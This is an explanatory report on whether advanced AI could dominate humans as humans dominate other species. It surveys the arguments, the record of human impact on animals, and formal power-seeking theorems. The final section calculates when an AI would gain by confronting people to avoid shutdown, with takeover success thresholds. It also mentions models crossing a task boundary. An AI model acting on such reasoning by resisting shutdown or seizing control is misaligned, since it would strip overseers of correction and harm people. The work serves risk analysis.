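# Would advanced AI threaten humans as a dominant species threatens others?

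## The comparison between AI and a dominant species

According to the second species argument, AI more capable than humans would control humanity's future roughly as humans control that of other animals. Gorillas, for example, are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls his version the "gorilla problem".

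AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* is a wiki entry that breaks the reasoning into premises. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term potential.) With one of its steps split in two, the argument goes:

1. Humans control what happens to other species because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. AI will come to exceed humans in those abilities.
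3. AI will therefore control humanity's future.
4. That would be bad for humans.

The "therefore" in premise 3 relies on a general rule that the species with the greatest cognitive ability ends up in control, and human history provides only one example of this. Premise 4 needs a claim about what AI would do once it had control, because humans control the future of dogs and many dogs do well. AI Impacts combines two outcomes in a single step, in which humans lose control of the future and the future loses most of its value.

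In this report, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, which is its goal. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent more broadly, as anything that perceives and acts, which includes thermostats and corporations. The agents that matter for a comparison with species are closer to those the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Those systems pursue objectives guided by a model of the world, as a person does who wants to be in New York and so buys a ticket and gets up early to pack. Being an agent in this sense doesn't imply having feelings or consciousness.

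Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* quotes a similar definition from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI is aligned if its goals match what its developers or humanity would want, and misaligned if they don't.

### From Butler's letter to the gorilla problem

The comparison predates the computer. Samuel Butler (1863) applied the theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, which he signed "Cellarius". He observed that machines descend from simpler machines, and that their usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among animals. He expected people to keep increasing the machines' power and self-regulation until humans became the inferior race, and man was to the machine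 "what the horse and the dog are to man".

Butler thought that life under the machines might be quite comfortable. People mostly treat their horses and sheep kindly, and he expected machines to treat humans the same way, because they would depend on humans to feed them, mend them and above all reproduce them. He still ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he returned to the danger that humans would come to rank below machines as animals rank below humans.

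Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, reached a similar expectation without drawing on biology. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that thinking machines would not take long to surpass human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". Russell quotes this line and takes it as a response to the question of how humans can keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves. The question arises because intelligence gives humans power over other species, and humans are going to build systems with more of it. Turing's prediction does not cover whether the machines would treat people well.

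Russell compares humans facing advanced AI to gorillas in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reprints. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell thinks the problem may be solvable. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which he expects would make them more deferential.

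Bostrom has defended premise 1 directly. His short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), which predates his book of the same name, attributes human dominance to brains rather than to muscles or teeth, because brains made complex societies and the accumulation of technology possible. In a 2015 talk, he used chimpanzees to answer people who would simply switch off a dangerous AI. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he argued that chimpanzees and Neanderthals also had reasons to switch humanity off. They failed, he said, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent agent would be much better at that than humans are. This is an argument for the "therefore" in 3, since it gives a reason why the less intelligent side could not take control back.

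The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the argument but found its short version too vague. In *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that performs well across the range of tasks that people can do), Ngo (2020) defends four claims in its place: (1) people will build superintelligent AI; (2) it will consist of autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; (3) those goals will be misaligned, by which he means that they aim at outcomes undesirable by human standards and trade off against human goals; and (4) these agents will gain control of humanity's future. He claims only a significant chance that all this will happen, and only if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it.

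This version adds agency and misalignment as premises, which the four-line version leaves out. Ngo ranks his confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier ones hold. He is most confident that AI will become much more intelligent than humans, then that misaligned agents of that kind would gain control, then that AI will be misaligned, and least confident that it will pursue large-scale goals. He concedes that his reasoning about AI's goals may rely too much on the human case.

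Sam Altman, now head of the AI company OpenAI, has drawn the comparison in two ways that do not fit together well. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) thought it most probable that a superhuman machine would not care about humans much either way and would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. Two years later, in *The Merge*, he described a rivalry, arguing that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so the best hope for humans is to merge with the machines.

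The shortest version of the argument has one premise. In *Gentleness and the Artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) writes that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." He uses this version when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, and calls it "very far from airtight logic". He also regrets that it presents a new kind of mind mainly as a competitor and leaves little room for curiosity or respect.

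Carlsmith had given his reasons in the 2021 report. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Human control over other species has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for the control humans do have. AI Impacts lists similar counterexamples. Elephants do not dominate moths in any obvious sense, and calculators do not dominate humans despite being better than all of them at arithmetic.

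These cases refute the rule that the more intelligent species always controls the less intelligent one. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that ability beyond some threshold brings control and that only humans have crossed it so far. We need historical evidence to determine whether the threshold lies in individual brains or in a culture that stores what many people have learned.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a difference in origins. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will shape much of the process that produces AI. This difference bears mainly on premise 4, because people who gave an AI good goals might lose control to it without being harmed. But he notes that whether people will have adequate control over the process is a substantially further question, and he finds the parallels between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering".

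### Three questions in one comparison

Accepting the whole gorilla comparison means answering three questions: whether AI would be more powerful than humans, whether it would use that power against human interests, and whether it would do so out of hostility or indifference. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. Butler expected machines to become more powerful than humans but to treat them kindly. In 2015, Altman expected AI to destroy humans without bearing them ill will.

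Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. This definition doesn't mention intentions. A parent has nearly complete power over an infant in this sense, and the infant is usually better off for it. So evidence that AI is gaining on humans in ability, however strong, cannot by itself establish premise 4.

Harm also requires a conflict of goals. Russell traces this conflict to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He argues that people can't completely and correctly specify everything they care about, so a highly competent machine will pursue its stated objective at the expense of whatever they left out.

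The journalist Carl Franzen doubts that it would come to this. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. But intelligence in the sense that Russell and Bostrom use, skill at reaching goals, does not guarantee that an agent will have any particular goals. Franzen also argues that humans could fight back with comparably powerful AIs on their side. This argument depends on relative power, so it would hold even if the hostile AI did not value humanity at all.

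Franzen argues that such an AI would not exterminate humans deliberately. Few of the writers above rely on hostile intent, meaning a desire to harm or subdue humans as an end in itself. Most have in mind an indifferent agent, one that gives human welfare no weight and does harm as a side effect. The usual reason for expecting serious harm from such an agent is instrumental convergence, the thesis that survival, resources and power help with almost any final goal.

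An AI does not need to set its own goals to threaten people. In July 2026 a commentator named Jackson played down an incident in which OpenAI's models had crossed a boundary while trying to finish a task. He told Fortune (2026) that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, would involve both people losing control of the AI and AI "setting its own goals", and that the second "didn't happen at all". On Russell's account this is not very reassuring, because the harmful objectives are ones that people give the AI. Jackson also observed that OpenAI could still shut the models down, which matters more because it concerns people's power over the AI.

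An agent's motive affects what people could do about the danger it poses. An agent that wanted humans to suffer would have little reason to accept a deal that spared them, but an indifferent agent might accept one if fighting would leave it worse off.

### Capability and danger in late 2026

Russell wrote in 2022 that general-purpose AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs. He also expected no single moment at which AI would overtake human intelligence, because its abilities vary so much between tasks. Those abilities are now far greater but still uneven. In December 2026, a model built by the AI company Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving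 a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Yet when Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* on questions that people find easy, the best five averaged only 86% once they had to be right consistently. For premise 2, the abilities that matter are those that confer power. Carlsmith's list of these includes research, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and the mathematics and software results are relevant to the first two.

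Some AI safety researchers rate the danger as high and near. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, Tom's Hardware reported in September in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Carlsmith estimated in 2021 that the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. These estimates are for different events, since a takeover could leave everyone alive, and Carlsmith counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

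Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, thinks such risks are overstated. He expects AI to develop gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for any one actor to gain a lasting advantage. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, and counted 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The two agree about the current state of AI, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

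## How humans came to dominate other species and what became of them

The first premise of the second species argument is that humans control other species because of superior cognitive abilities. This is a claim about the past, so archaeologists, anthropologists and ecologists have evidence about it. They also have a long record of how humans have used that control, which is relevant to the fourth premise, that losing control to AI would be bad for humans.

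### What human dominance rests on

AI Impacts describes humans as dominant in the sense that when they and other animals want the same land for different uses, humans usually get their way. Elephants don't dominate moths, but this is a weak counterexample under that definition because the two seldom want the same thing. The definition doesn't explain why humans win, and the main candidate explanations are individual intelligence, culture accumulated over generations, cooperation in large groups, and technology.

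Carlsmith thinks that a single human relying on intelligence alone, with no help and no education, would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who has written about how people struggle without cultural learning.

One of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. People make it edible by extensive leaching and toasting, a traditional process that protects them even if they don't know why it works. Cyanide can cause serious long-term harm in amounts too small to taste, so a clever cook who judged by taste might drop steps that looked pointless and would have no quick way to discover the mistake.

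*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* retells the example and explains more generally where such practices come from. Many people of fairly modest intelligence, inventing and selecting ideas over generations, can develop techniques far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of inferior versions.

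The recent growth of human power supports the same conclusion. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) reports that the combined weight of the world's mammals has roughly quadrupled since 1850, because people and their livestock multiplied even as wild mammals declined. The article attributes this growth to fossil fuels, synthetic fertilizer, more productive crops and cleared land. Human brains cannot have changed enough in 170 years to account for it.

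Earlier kinds of human also hunted large animals capably, but severe extinctions became widespread only as *Homo sapiens* spread. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues suggest in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (2024) that differences in population density and culture explain why. But *Homo sapiens* may also have thought differently from earlier humans, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of culture from those of brain differences.

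Culture also depends on intelligence. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* reports that social learning becomes reliably established only among learners of intermediate capacity, because those with too little don't produce cues reliable enough to copy and those with plenty hardly need to copy. The paper leaves tests in real species to future work, but it compares its result to earlier findings that cumulative culture appears only above certain thresholds of individual problem-solving. Such thresholds would explain why chimpanzees, though more intelligent than mice, never came to control them.

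Cooperation may have come before the most sophisticated forms of culture. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces these forms to the way hunter-gatherers live. Foragers share camps with unrelated people, cooperate with them, and move often between camps. The paper argues that the resulting network of groups within groups allowed teaching, innovation and the recombination of ideas to evolve as they did.

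Technology then multiplied what people could do. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, credit human thinking and cooperation with producing hunting tools that range from stone projectiles to motor vehicles with equipment for detecting prey. Such tools can make an animal's defences a disadvantage. For example, many fish swim in schools, which normally helps them but makes them easy to catch in nets.

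So the objection that humans owe their dominance to culture rather than intelligence is half right. It weakens the idea that humans dominate because a clever individual can outwit a gorilla. But premise 1 still holds if we revise it to say that control comes from what large groups of sufficiently intelligent individuals build up over time.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) disputes the value of intelligence for survival. Horseshoe crabs, which lack general intelligence, have existed for more than 450 million years, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000. In mass extinctions, small bodies and varied diets helped species survive, and there is no sign that intelligence did. Klotz also cites a finding that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction, because large brains go with long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters.

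These facts are about how long a lineage lasts, whereas premise 1 is about which species prevails in a conflict. Horseshoe crabs have persisted without controlling what happens to other species. The biological disadvantage of large brains also would not apply to AI, which does not reproduce by pregnancy.

### Which of these advantages AI could have

AI hardware could exceed the individual brain in speed and size. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern chip can run at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres a second, and light in an optical cable travels about a million times faster. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These figures describe physical limits and don't measure intelligence, which also depends on the program the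 hardware runs.

Unlike a lone human without access to culture, a language model starts with much of the knowledge that people have written down, because developers train it on enormous quantities of human writing. It lacks some of what people pass on by demonstration. Carlsmith adds that people can copy and edit artificial systems much more easily than brains, and that information moves more easily between such systems. Each new human expert, by contrast, has to start from childhood and takes decades to train.

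Ngo expects superintelligence to take the form of many cooperating copies by default, because duplicating an AGI would be easy and useful. *Commentary on AGI safety from first principles* argues, however, that an AI might endanger its own goal by copying itself, because it would create a group more powerful than itself whose behaviour it could not fully predict. If AI systems can't solve that problem, they might form large groups more slowly than Ngo expects.

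Developers also have some influence over how AIs cooperate. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo suggests that training may involve a trade-off between making individual AIs more intelligent and running more copies so that they learn to cooperate on a larger scale. Developers could also encourage or discourage detailed communication between AIs.

Carlsmith considers skill at creating and using technology one of the main things that would make advanced AI formidable. He compares groups of AIs with human corporations, which can do much more than any one person but are limited by human abilities and guided by human values. A corporation made up entirely of AIs would have neither constraint. For now, AI systems need people to build their chips and power stations.

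If culture explains human dominance, humans are better placed against AI than gorillas were against humans, because they already have science, institutions and weapons and can use AI to improve all of these. It is doubtful how much this would protect them. Both sides in past contests between human groups had culture and language, but Klotz, though sceptical about intelligence, accepts that the more technologically sophisticated have tended to prevail within decades or centuries.

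### What humans did with their control

Large land mammals suffered first. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammal weighing a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000, according to Svenning and colleagues. The extinct species include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Few small animals or plants went extinct over the same period.

Scientists have long debated whether humans or the climate caused these extinctions. Svenning and colleagues argue that earlier ice ages were at least as severe but did not wipe out the largest animals across whole continents. Relatives of the elephant lived in Europe from 18 million years ago until 10,000 years ago. The dates of the extinctions also match the spread of people better than they match any single change in climate. Most of the Australian extinctions happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, those in the Americas began roughly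 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand's happened only about 600 years ago. Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived beside humans and their ancestors the longest, lost the least.

Two more studies support this reading. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) tested both explanations against country-by-country data on the mammals that disappeared. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) used the genomes of 139 surviving large mammal species to estimate their past numbers. More than 90% had declined sharply, and none had grown significantly. Svenning co-wrote both studies and the review, so the three are not independent. According to the review, the topic remains controversial and nobody has found kill sites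 in Australia. Still, the differences in timing between continents are hard to explain without people.

Nothing suggests that the hunters wanted to wipe out these species. The review rejects the idea of a rapid "blitzkrieg", partly because kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. Large animals breed slowly, so even moderate hunting can kill them faster than they reproduce. People who depended on such animals were destroying their own food supply, probably too gradually for any one generation to notice.

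Humans now use a far wider range of animals than other predators do. Darimont and colleagues examined conservation records for 46,755 vertebrate species and found that people hunt, fish or collect 14,663 of them, or 31%. They also compared humans with 19 other predators, each within its own range, and found that humans took about 5 to 300 times as many species. People use every species that jaguars are known to prey on.

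Only about 55% of the species that people use are killed for food. On land, people take nearly twice as many species for the pet trade as for food. Sport hunting and collecting trophies and ornaments, which come closest to killing for its own sake, affect 8% of exploited land species. Human use threatens 39% of all exploited species. For many others, including most bony fishes, the records don't list it as a threat. Indigenous communities fished Pacific herring sustainably for millennia before industrial fleets caused the stocks to collapse.

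Our World in Data reports that humans now make up 36% of the world's mammals by weight, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. The total weight of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to about 60 million today, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). African elephants alone weighed about as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals do now.

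The figures for wild mammals are rough because researchers have worldwide population counts for only about 6% of land species and must estimate the rest. Critics using another method estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, well above the roughly 20 million that the institute's figures imply for all wild land mammals. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered that about 85% of that weight came from ten species and that the method produces unreasonably high population sizes. Our World in Data expects the wild share to stay far below 10% under any reasonable assumptions.

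Species losses continue. Svenning and colleagues count about 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more as at risk of extinction. The intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES estimated in 2019 that species were dying out at least tens to hundreds of times faster than the average over the past ten million years. Darimont and colleagues cite a global assessment that found the main causes of biodiversity loss to be changes in land and sea use and the direct exploitation of wildlife.

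People who change how land is used rarely think about the animals living there. Livestock occupy over a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, and pasture covers 70% of the deforested part of the Amazon, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*. A rancher who clears forest wants grass for cattle and would clear the same land whether or not monkeys lived there.

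Human settlement can have a large effect on wildlife. *Underperformance of African Protected Area Networks* compares parks, game ranches and hunting areas in Zambia. The combined weight of wild hoofed animals averaged 268 kilograms per square kilometre where people had settled and 1,755 where they had not. Settlers may hunt as well as farm, so the gap doesn't measure competition for land alone. The difference was nearly as large between areas where companies or charities invested in conservation (1,592 kilograms) and areas where they did not (233).

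### How the fates of species differed

Human control led to very different outcomes for different animals, and sometimes for the same animal at different times.

| Animals | What happened to them | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Giant ground sloths | Exterminated | Usefulness, as prey |
| Aurochs, the wild ancestors of cattle | Exterminated in the wild; their descendants farmed in vast numbers | Usefulness |
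| Hoofed animals in settled parts of Zambia | Displaced or much reduced | Competition for land, probably with hunting |
| Great whales | Hunted on an industrial scale, then protected | Usefulness, then human concern |
| Wolves in Europe | Persecuted, then increasingly tolerated | Hostility over livestock, then human concern |
| Wild pigs outside their native range | Introduced by people, now widely treated as pests | Usefulness, then hostility, which has not removed them |
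| Dogs | Kept as companions and workers; many live as strays | Usefulness and affection |
| Horses in the United States | Bred for work, then replaced by machines | Usefulness, then the loss of it |
| Mountain gorillas | Confined to small areas of forest, then protected | Competition for land, then human concern and tourist income |

Wolves come closest to being victims of hostility. Farmers and governments in Europe killed them deliberately for centuries, and many people hated them. But the usual reason for killing them was to protect sheep and cattle, which isn't strictly hostile intent. The same is true of the smallpox virus, which people deliberately eradicated because it killed them. Europe now has more than 18 times as many grey wolves as in the early 1960s, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater tolerance of them.

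Wild pigs show that human control has limits. According to *Biotic and abiotic factors predicting the global distribution and population density*, they are among the 100 most harmful invasive species, and no large mammal except humans has a wider range. People carried them to new continents and now struggle to get rid of them. Unlike the giant animals of the ice age, pigs breed fast and eat almost anything.

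Some species have multiplied greatly because they are useful to humans. Cattle make up about 38% of the weight of all mammals, although their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. Poultry probably outweigh all wild birds by more than two to one. But most farmed animals live in confinement, and people kill them as soon as it is profitable. A species can therefore multiply under human control while its members live short, unpleasant lives, so humanity's survival would not by itself show that AI had treated people well.

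Dogs did better, at least those with homes. The world has between 700 million and a billion dogs, which together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. People chose which traits to breed them for. The relationship usually suits both sides, but the owner decides where a dog lives, what it eats and whether it has puppies.

Horses also depended on being useful to people, and their numbers fell when machines replaced them. They had disappeared from North America in the prehistoric extinctions, and they flourished after Europeans brought them back. In the 1910s, the United States had more than 20 million horses and mules, most of them working on farms and roads. Tractors, trucks and cars then did the same work more cheaply, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Owners bred fewer replacements and sent many animals to slaughter. They had nothing against horses, and quite a few were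 fond of them, but the animals' work no longer justified the cost of feeding them.

Butler hoped machines would treat humans kindly because the machines would need them. The American case shows that mutualism, a relationship that leaves both parties better off, gives the weaker party little protection once the stronger one finds a substitute. People kept the remaining horses mostly because they enjoyed riding and racing them.

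Humans nearly wiped out whales because whales were useful to them. Industrial whaling did most of its damage in the mid-20th century, and concern for whales came too late to prevent most of the loss, though it did prevent extinction. Commercial hunting of the great whales has been banned for about 40 years, but the Weizmann Institute reports that the total weight of marine mammals is still only about 30% of what it was in 1850.

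Mountain gorillas are the most encouraging case and the closest to Russell's comparison. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) reports that their number rose from about 300 in 1990 to 1,063, though the earlier figure may cover only one of the two surviving populations. The 1,063 total is older than the headline implies. It comes from counts in 2015 and 2018, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), and preliminary results from a new census show further growth. In 2018 conservationists moved the gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

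Concern for gorillas was only part of the reason. Joward Baluku, a Ugandan wildlife official, told Xinhua that people who live near the forests receive a share of the income from gorilla tourism, which helps them see the animals as a livelihood and less as a threat. The gorillas had no way to bargain for this, and they could not stop a later government from ending it.

The remaining dangers to the gorillas are mostly accidental. Baluku counts diseases caught from humans among the biggest, along with armed conflict in the eastern Congo and changes in vegetation as the climate warms. Some of the people who infect gorillas may be visitors whose fees pay for the animals' protection. An AI that cared about humans as much as people care about gorillas could still do humans serious harm by accident, and an indifferent one would have no reason to set land aside for them.

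## Whether a capable agent would seek power without any hostility

A rancher who clears forest wants the land that monkeys live on. It is less obvious what an AI indifferent to humans would want from them, or why it would mind if they switched it off. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that acquiring resources and staying switched on would help an agent achieve most goals.

### From a harmless goal to a reason for power

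In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built to play chess would, unless its designers took great care, resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He later summarized the main point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot that is off can't play chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot would also resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

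Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. On this view, the argument is about what an agent has reason to do, so it would apply even to a machine with no evolved motives.

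Bostrom's version of the argument rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping the same final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

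Applied to an AI that is indifferent to humans, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI has a goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. It is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running, keeps the goal and controls more resources.
3. If it is capable enough, it will recognise this.
4. People can switch it off or change its goal, and they hold resources it could use.
5. It therefore has a reason to weaken people's control.
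6. Harm to people doesn't count against doing so, and only the costs and risks to its own goal do.

A capable agent could seek power without hostile intent, but some agents would have little reason to preserve themselves or their current goals. An AI with a task that ends this afternoon gains little from surviving until next year. Bostrom notes that software able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. An agent might even change its goals on purpose, for example by adopting the final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it to honour a deal.

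The fifth step also doesn't show that an agent would seek power, because an agent with a reason to do so may have better reasons not to. Most of the technical work since 2012 has tried to establish how often the reason for seeking power would outweigh the reasons against it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that turned the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware to complete its assigned task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Sceptics have replied that such worries project human traits onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with a proof that assumes nothing about instincts.

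The analysis uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal agent chooses the actions that collect the most reward over time.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, and the right door leads to a room with three exits, each to a different end state. All four end states, including shutdown, are permanent. Their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so it will head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, and three are behind the right door, so the agent should go right three times in four. With 99 exits, it should go right 99 times in 100. The agent usually avoids shutdown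 because most of the end states are behind the other door, even though it places no value on survival as such.

The result holds even if the rewards aren't drawn independently. Suppose the reward is 3 for shutdown and 2, 1 and 0 for the other end states. An agent with these rewards goes left. But the same four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and 18 of them put the 3 behind the right door. The theorem generalises this to any initial beliefs about the rewards, showing that at least as many reshufflings of them favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. This is the sense in which Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions make power-seeking optimal.

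Their measure of power is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the rewards it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the best total reward obtainable starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the room with three exits has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

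The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, which no real system does in a complicated world. It also assumes a symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, relaxes the first assumption. It covers many ways of choosing, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

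Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, a further difficulty that Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable*, a paper about human oversight of AI. Clark also cites a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who conclude that an agent which has learned some goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument starts from training, so it is closer to how developers build AI, but it is still mathematics rather than an experiment.

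### When confronting humans would pay

Turner and colleagues' agent avoids shutdown by choosing another door. A real AI might have to stop people from shutting it down, and it could lose a lot by doing so. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) works out when the AI would gain more than it lost.

In his model, an AI earns a reward r at every step for as long as it runs. While people remain in control, there is a probability p at each step that they shut it down permanently. At any point the AI can confront them, which costs it C once and frees it from the risk of shutdown for ever. Its incentive to confront, Δ, is the value of confronting at once minus the value of never doing so:

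Δ = −C + γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The last term is the reward the AI expects from cooperating, with the future discounted by both γ and the chance of surviving each step, 1 − p. Take r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01. Cooperating is then worth about 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C, so Δ is about 48.75 − C. The AI gains from a confrontation unless C exceeds about 49 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI with γ = 0.9, facing a 10% risk of shutdown at each step, would gain only if C were below about 3.74. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, it would not confront people even if C were zero.

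In this model, the AI gains only safety from shutdown, because it earns the same r before and after the confrontation. If γ stays at 0.99 and p falls to one in 10,000, Δ is slightly negative even when confrontation carries no penalty. A more patient AI, with a higher γ, would make Δ positive again.

Saklakov overstates the findings of Turner and colleagues when he concludes that an AI would want to avoid shutdown under "almost all" reward functions and treats the exceptions as vanishingly rare. They show this only for most reward functions, and in the example with two doors, a quarter of the random agents prefer shutdown. Saklakov's result for aligned AI is also less informative than it sounds, because he assumes the peaceful outcome by representing alignment as a cost C so large that confrontation could never be worthwhile.

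He then lets people respond. They can trust the AI or shut it down pre-emptively, the AI can cooperate or fight, and each side knows the other's incentives. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. If Δ is positive, the AI would fight people who trusted it, so people do better to shut it down first, and no peaceful equilibrium exists. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium.

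Saklakov counts Δ = 0 as a case of conflict, because people can't rely on an AI that would lose nothing by betraying them. But peace is still an equilibrium by the usual definition, though a fragile one, because the AI would also gain nothing by betraying them.

A negative Δ doesn't guarantee peace, because people may not know that it is negative. Saklakov argues that calculating Δ for a complex AI may be intractable, and people who wrongly suspect the AI may strike first. The formula also treats p as fixed, although frightened people would be quicker to shut the AI down, which would raise p and give the AI more reason to fight. And neither side can make an offer, unlike the parties in the bargaining model of war.

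The model's most important assumption is that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, and that people permanently shut the AI down if it fails. The value of confrontation becomes −C + qγr/(1 − γ), and with the original numbers Δ = 99q − 50.25 − C. The AI then needs a chance of success above about 51% to prefer confrontation when C = 0, and above about 61% when C = 10. An AI with a 40% chance would do better to cooperate, so a peaceful equilibrium exists, unlike in the original model.

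The chance it needs depends heavily on how likely people are to shut it down anyway. With γ = 0.99 and r = 1:

| Risk of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating | Gain from a free takeover that is certain to succeed | Chance of success needed for a free attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 | 51% |
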